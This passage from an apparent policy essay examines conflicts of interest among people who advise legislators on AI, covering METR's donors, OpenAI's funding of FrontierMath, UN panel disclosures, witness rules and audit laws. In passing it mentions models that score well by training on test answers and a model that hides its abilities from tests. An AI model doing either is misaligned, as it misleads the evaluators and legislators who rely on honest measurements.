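Bass's accusations are in tension. If METR wants to protect Anthropic's share price, it has a reason to play down the dangers of Anthropic's models. But Bass also says the network spreads alarm about AI, and if that alarm led to a ban on training more powerful models, the shares would probably fall sharply.

The two accusations are compatible if the alarm leads to rules that burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Restrictions on open-weight models might do that. A group trying to protect its donors' shares would support such restrictions and avoid calling for a pause. Legislators can compare that prediction with what a group has asked for.

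Some of the most prominent people in AI safety don't fit it. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Bak-Coleman cites Guidelight as an example of an evaluator with close ties to industry and safety donors.

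This is good evidence against the idea that everyone in the network protects Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about a typical group, because reporters notice loud critics and can't quote people who stayed silent. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that relying on wealth from Anthropic weakens an organisation's capacity to say that Anthropic needs constraints, even if the company is behaving well and everyone involved is honest. A group could criticise AI companies in general for years before anyone learned whether it would criticise Anthropic on an important issue.

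METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which one would not expect of an evaluator trying to protect the share price.

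The review isn't conclusive, partly because investors might like to hear that a company's models are more capable than it has admitted. It is also hard to say what METR would have concluded with different donors. A better test would be to compare its reviews of Anthropic with its reviews of companies in which its donors have no stake, much as researchers compared FDA committee members with and without ties to a drug's maker. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so this may become possible, although the companies also differ in their models and the access they allow.

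Donors can also push groups towards more regulation than the groups would otherwise support. An organisation that wanted to please Moskovitz in late 2026 would call for a slowdown, against the interests of anyone holding Anthropic shares. Legislators who are sceptical of regulation have reason to take this possibility seriously. But this pressure comes from the donor's convictions, so disclosing or selling the shares would not remove it. Nor would those measures remove the influence of a venture capitalist who funds a think tank because they sincerely believe regulation will hold back progress.

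Legislators can also compare a group's recommendations with what Anthropic funds. According to Canelakes, the company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. If a safety group asks for the same rules as Public First Action, legislators cannot tell from its advice whether it would oppose the company. If it asks for rules that Public First Action opposes and that would cost Anthropic a lot, its advice is more credible, as in Krishna and Morgan's model of experts who speak against their own interests.

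Shared funding also affects how much weight to give agreement between groups. Suppose three organisations tell a senator that large AI models need outside audits, and all three depend on one donor who strongly favours audits. The donor may have chosen the groups because they held that view, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with different donors. The senator's staff therefore need to know who funds each group, even if none of the groups' employees own shares in AI companies.

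### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Late disclosure can cause trouble even when the funding had a reasonable purpose. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. At the time, the best models could solve less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

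On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that it had been a mistake not to be more open. OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the mathematicians.

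OpenAI's access mattered because a model that has trained on a test's answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the material, and that Epoch would keep some problems hidden from the company to check its results. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that the company cheated.

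OpenAI funded FrontierMath directly, so an ordinary funding statement would have revealed the conflict. But Epoch did not disclose the funding for more than a month. During that time, readers of the benchmark had no reason to ask about OpenAI's access, and the mathematicians had no chance to decide whether to contribute on those terms. An official who cited FrontierMath as independent evidence would have made an honest mistake. Epoch intended to disclose the funding eventually, but its contract gave OpenAI influence over the timing.

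### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has faced a similar dispute over its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 to give governments yearly assessments of AI. Their first report came out in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva that July.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel named its donors in the report but did not say how much they gave or on what conditions. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth. The report also contained no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel asked the public to trust it without providing the information needed to judge whether it should.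 They did not regard the omissions as evidence that anyone had captured the panel, and said they did not doubt its members' integrity.

They also questioned the evidence the panel relied on. The panel warned that AI developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but its report's claims about AI's abilities drew heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One example was an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling, a measure best known from METR's work. A legislator who reads METR's research and then finds a similar estimate in a UN report may think a second body has confirmed it independently.

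The article included its own disclosures, each a sentence or two long. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the publisher, Tech Policy Press, had received grants from the Omidyar Network.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the panel, members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. This does not contradict the complaint, because members can disclose interests to the UN without governments or the public ever seeing them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that the founding resolution did not set out how the panel's procedures would be decided, because governments could not agree on detailed principles.

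In September 2026, Byline Times reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies the panel was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published on September 25, reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after the newspaper's investigation into funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. This was a change of emphasis from the FAQ, which says the disclosure requirement protects the panel's independence.

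A general acknowledgement is of limited help to a government deciding how far to rely on the report. The government needs to know which members have ties to which donors, and which parts of the report those members worked on. Without those details, the acknowledgement may lower trust in all 40 members, including those with no such ties, as Open Payments may have lowered trust in doctors who took no money.

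## Disclosure and recusal rules for AI advice to legislators

Members of the UN's AI panel must at least disclose their interests to the UN, but many people who advise legislators on AI don't have to. The rules for these advisers mostly cover government money and paid lobbying, so an adviser can follow all of them without disclosing shares in an AI company.

### What witnesses must declare

The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes the US House of Representatives' "Truth-in-Testimony" rule. Witnesses who don't represent a government must submit a CV. They must also list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the hearing's subject that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer,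 adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in that subject. The House publishes these statements no later than a day after the testimony.

The founder of an AI testing company who sits on its board would therefore have to declare the post, but not the shares. A founder who left the board but kept the shares would have nothing to declare. The same is true of a researcher whose salary comes from a donor with a fortune in Anthropic stock. But a professor with a small federal grant for AI research has to state its amount and source.

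The rule also leaves witnesses to judge which funding is relevant. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a review of House disclosure forms by the watchdog group POGO, examined 21 appearances before the Foreign Affairs Committee by experts from one think tank between 2016 and 2018. The experts reported relevant funding from foreign governments in six cases and none in 14, and one form was missing. The forms also varied in detail. If the House extended its rule to private donors, an AI safety group with a large general-purpose grant could reasonably be unsure whether the grant "related" to a hearing on model testing.

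House committees may adopt stricter rules than the chamber's, so a committee that handles AI bills could add shares and donors to its own disclosure form. But if a committee breaks its own rules, members usually can't use that to block a bill on the House floor.

The Senate asks less of witnesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), most committees require written testimony at least a day ahead. The report lists no requirement to declare interests, although each committee can set its own rules. Witnesses at legislative hearings rarely testify under oath. Altman disclosed to a Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI, but only because Senator Kennedy happened to ask about his pay. Senators often send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and committees can print the answers in the record. Any senator could use these questions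 to ask about shares and donors without a new rule.

Under the *Committee Rules* of the California Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection, a witness who cites a study must give the committee's lawyer a copy at least seven business days before the hearing, or the committee normally won't consider it. The rules contain no similar requirement about the witness's finances. Another California Senate committee's *Committee Rules* have the bill's author name its sponsors on a worksheet for staff. Such a worksheet would have listed the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's centre as a sponsor of SB 1047, but not his stake in Gray Swan.

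The same rules hold legislators to a higher standard, forbidding committee members to take any part in a bill in which they have a personal interest. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters (2026), the chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee announced that a colleague would recuse himself from one bill. She then allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each and asked other speakers for little more than their name and organisation. That is too little time to explain a complicated shareholding. The committee's written analysis of the bill, which members receive before the hearing, would be a better place to disclose one.

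California's lobbying law requires some paid advisers to register. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) counts employees as lobbyists if they spend at least a third of their paid time in a month communicating directly with officials to influence decisions, and contractors if they earn $2,000 or more in a month for doing so. People who lobby without pay are exempt, and so are employees who attend a meeting as subject experts alongside their employer's registered lobbyist. A volunteer with $5 million in AI shares can therefore lobby a senator without registering, so working without pay removes a duty to disclose but leaves the conflict of interest in place.

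Californians can't easily find out who wrote to a committee either. Two bills would have required the legislature to publish the letters it receives about bills, including lobbyists' letters, but neither got a hearing (Cai, *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*, June 2026).

### Appointed advisers and auditors

People with an official post face stricter rules. In the United States, Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, applies even to unpaid advisers in the executive branch, but it does not apply to a senator's unpaid advisers.

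The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 68, the experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and each must publicly declare their interests. The European Commission must also have procedures for managing conflicts. These requirements go well beyond what Congress asks of witnesses. But a company that only audits AI models, or a foundation that holds a provider's shares, may not count as a provider, so the public declarations matter even for experts who pass the independence test.

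Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. Auditors must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

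These rules prevent an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still has a reason to be lenient because the developer can choose a different one next time. An auditor who would lose a $500,000 contract by writing a harsh report has a conflict of interest even if this year's fee is fixed.

### Three ways to handle experts' declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare who can see experts' declarations of interests at three international scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes individual members' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

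A public database lets outsiders catch omissions, as researchers did when they compared surgeons' declarations with the Open Payments database. If experts disclose their interests before a meeting, listeners can take them into account while hearing the advice. Confidential review protects experts' privacy and may encourage them to be frank, but readers then have to trust the reviewers because they don't have the information they would need to discount the advice themselves.

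Tucker and colleagues favour detailed public declarations for the UN's AI panel, a standing committee on conflicts, recusal rules and balanced author teams. They have good reason to want more than disclosure, because four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must also write the conflict-of-interest rules that will apply to themselves, whereas member governments decide the IPCC's policy.

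No study has tested which of these systems produces better advice, but a legislature can combine them. Committee staff could publish declarations before a hearing and keep them in a database, and an ethics office could privately review details whose publication would intrude on an adviser's family.

### Disclosure tied to recommendations

Even with a complete list of an adviser's shares, a legislator must still work out which parts of the advice they affect. Advisers can identify those parts themselves, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) do in *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks projects that would protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and two of them are co-founders with equity. The disclosure statement names the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including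 protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also says that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the statement links that company to the paper's recommendations on agents.

Five of the ten projects ranked highest for importance match recommendations that the statement ties to one of the two companies. That doesn't prove bias, because the rankings drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, and people who think auditing is important are also the most likely to start auditing companies. But a legislator's staff would know which five projects need a second opinion. They would have no such reason to doubt the proposal for tamper-proof hardware to protect a model's weights, the numbers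 that determine how it behaves.

The disclosure omits the value of the co-founders' equity and lists no interest for an author at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that might also sell more if governments adopted the recommendations.

RAND gave the statement to peer reviewers who had no financial interest in the organisations affected. It asked them whether the method could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. According to the paper, research shows that reviewers become more critical when they know about authors' conflicts. But the largest trial, at an emergency medicine journal, found no such effect. RAND's approach may still work better, though nobody has tested this, because its reviewers had specific questions to answer, while the journal's reviewers had no guidance on how to use the declarations.

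Disclosure of a job change should include dates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies, including Google, on how much they reveal about their models. According to a note, Kevin Klyman started a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled all the scores, and took no further part in the project. His co-author Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

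The note discloses the conflict, the recusal and the check in three sentences. It would be more useful if it included the date when Klyman and Google first discussed the job, since a person hoping for an offer has a reason to be generous before the job begins. An outside reviewer would have been more independent than a co-author. The scores show no obvious favouritism, because Google's fell six points from the previous year and Anthropic's fell five.

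A legislature could ask every adviser for a similar statement that gives the value of each interest as a broad range. An adviser might write: "I have owned $1 million to $5 million of shares in a testing company since 2024. Clause 4, which requires yearly tests, would increase its sales." A nonprofit's researcher might write that the group's largest donor owns shares in an AI laboratory and that a licensing clause would probably lower the shares' value. Both statements show whether the clause would help or hurt the financial interest, which a legislator needs to know to discount the advice.

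### Which remedy suits which role

Rules should be stricter for people with more influence over a law, especially when nobody else can see that influence.

| Role | Suitable remedy | Strength of the evidence | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off witness | Disclosure for each clause, which staff check and circulate before the hearing | Moderate that disclosure discourages small interests, weak that legislators will discount correctly | Very low |
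| Partner in drafting a bill | Divestment before the work starts, or recusal from drafting | Moderate for early divestment, weak for recusal from single clauses | Moderate, because some founders won't sell |
| Standing adviser | Divestment at a price fixed on appointment, public declarations and a proper salary | Moderate from stock analysts, very little from officials | High where most experts hold private shares |
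| Embedded evaluator | No equity, no pay tied to results, and someone other than the company choosing and paying | Moderate that sponsors get kinder conclusions, weak that a neutral payer would prevent this | High at first, because few groups have the skills |

A witness speaks in public, other witnesses can reply, and the committee controls the text of the bill. Barring conflicted witnesses would therefore deprive the committee of their knowledge for little benefit. Staff should circulate the witnesses' disclosures, because people in the lottery experiments resisted bad advice better when they learned of the conflict from a note than when they heard it from the adviser. The committee can also use the disclosures to find a witness with the opposite interest.

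Disclosure is much less useful when an adviser helps draft a bill than when they only make recommendations. A senator who knows that an engineer has a stake in testing can reduce the engineer's recommendation of four tests a year to two. But correcting a biased definition of "large model" means writing a different one, which takes knowledge the senator lacks. So anyone who helps draft the bill should have no stake in it. Recusal from a few clauses is a poor substitute, because definitions affect the whole bill.

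Standing advisers deal with too many questions for someone to judge each one. A general ban on owning shares in individual AI companies is easier to apply, and Hogarth's terms show how to handle shares that take months to sell. The best evidence comes from the brokerages in the Global Settlement. But those firms had just paid heavy penalties, and an adviser who expects no penalty for a false declaration may behave differently.

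Evaluators who work inside AI companies need access that only the companies can give. An evaluator that refuses the companies' money, as METR does, still has donors with interests of their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims now depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. The Cochrane figures on industry-sponsored studies make the idea attractive, but they don't show that a clearinghouse would work.

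The table omits unpaid work because it isn't a suitable remedy for conflicts of interest in any of these roles. A legislature should ask volunteers the same questions it asks paid advisers.

### A founder who helps write an audit law

Suppose a researcher co-founded a firm that audits AI models and owns a quarter of it. A state senator asks her to help draft a bill that would require audits. If the bill covered 12 developers and required yearly audits at $500,000 each, the developers would spend $6 million a year, and her firm would earn $2 million of that if it won a third of the work. The firm would earn half as much from audits every two years, and twice as much if a broader definition of "developer" covered 24 companies.

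She benefits from strict rules in some clauses and lenient rules in others. She gains if the bill covers more developers, requires more frequent audits, and sets a demanding competence test that keeps accounting firms out of the market. But she would also gain from lenient rules on auditors' liability and from permission to sell consulting services to the developers she audits. A senator who assumed her advice was too strict throughout, and softened every clause a little, would offset her bias on the first three provisions but add to it on the last two.

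She could testify without selling anything. She would explain what each clause would do for her firm. The committee would also hear from a developer and from an accountant whose firm the competence test might exclude.

If the co-founder of an AI audit firm is going to help a senator draft a bill on audits, she should sell her shares or return them to the firm before the first meeting. Her co-founders are the most likely buyers, and the price should not depend on whether the bill passes, or she would still have a stake in it. She should also agree not to work for the firm for perhaps two years after the vote, because the prospect of returning would restore some of the financial interest she sold. She may still overrate audits, because she believed in them enough to start a company. The senator therefore also needs someone else's view on whether audits find dangerous flaws at all, and a record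 of what the co-founder wrote about audits before starting the firm.

If an adviser won't sell her stake, a committee lawyer who has none can write the bill and send her questions, such as what an auditor can learn from two weeks of access to a model. Her written answers would go into the public file. This is slower, and the lawyer may misunderstand a technical point, so the adviser should be able to correct factual errors in the finished draft. Those corrections should also be public, because an adviser can easily present a preference as a correction.

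Her firm might instead promise not to carry out the required audits, as Gray Swan said it would not design products to meet SB 1047's auditing requirements. But a company can drop such a promise once the law has passed. The bill could bar the firm from the audits for three years, which would remove most of the immediate gain, though the state might then lose one of its few competent auditors just when the law takes effect.

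If a reporter discovers an adviser's shares after the adviser has drafted a bill, selling them won't change what she wrote. Someone without a stake should review her clauses, starting with the competence test. The same goes for an engineer who owns $2 million of a developer's shares and drafts an exemption for a senator on the other side. He should have to sell the shares or leave the drafting to someone else.

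### When few people understand the system

The most practical objection to strict rules is that they would exclude the people who know how the systems work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies control much of the data needed to study their products and have far larger research budgets than academic laboratories. Outsiders have also been getting less information. Wan and colleagues found that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although they changed both the questions and the list of companies between the two years.

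The rules in the table limit this drawback by letting anyone testify or answer questions. People have to give up an interest only for drafting, standing posts and evaluations. Many choices in an AI bill also don't require rare expertise. Thousands of lawyers can draft a liability clause, but perhaps only a few dozen people can say whether a particular test would detect a model that hides its abilities. For questions that do require rare expertise, a legislature should make an exception if it has searched for an unconflicted expert and found none, and it should publish its reasons. FDA committees have mostly managed with few waivers, though their fields are older and larger.

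Insiders may also be less useful than their knowledge suggests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that industry scientists generally work under extensive confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. An engineer who knows the answer to a senator's question may therefore not be free to give it. In such cases, laws that give outside researchers access to companies' data would help more than a waiver, and would gradually increase the number of experts without a stake.

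### Accusations as a political weapon

Disclosure rules also give opponents material for attacks. If disclosure is voluntary, the most honest advisers can look the worst, because opponents can quote every small interest they declare. An adviser who declares nothing may escape attention, as Li largely did when she wrote against SB 1047.

Asking everyone the same questions would reduce this unfairness. The form should leave out trivial holdings and should not treat beliefs about AI as conflicts, or each side could use it to disqualify the other. Someone other than the bill's supporters and opponents should decide who must recuse. The chair of the California Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection already does not preside when it considers a bill the chair wrote. A legislator with a bill before the committee should likewise not rule on a witness's conflict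 of interest.

These rules would not stop a determined critic from alleging a conflict of interest, but declarations on record let others check the allegation, as researchers did with Kennedy's accusation against the vaccine committee.

### Government experts and their employers

Legislators who distrust both companies and donors might prefer government scientists. In the United States, the main candidates work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department division that tests new AI models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director.

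ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes how little protection the centre has. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

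A CAISI scientist could own no shares, take no company's money and still have a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the White House. Disclosure, divestment, recusal and unpaid work do nothing about that pressure, because it comes from the job. Fixed terms for directors and a legal duty to publish test results would address it more directly, though there is no good evidence yet on how well they would work for AI testing.

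The IPCC offers a partial model. Governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues call the most serious threat to the IPCC's independence. But scientists write the full reports, so readers can check whether the summary has softened their findings. Nobody outside government can make that comparison for CAISSI while its reports remain unpublished.

A national clearinghouse for evaluators could have the same problem if the White House controlled its budget, and a different one if AI companies paid for it. Legislators may do better to consult several evaluators who each depend on different people. If a company's auditor, a government laboratory and a donor-funded group all find the same flaw in a model, a senator has good reason to believe them, provided they ran their own tests and did not all rely on data the company chose.
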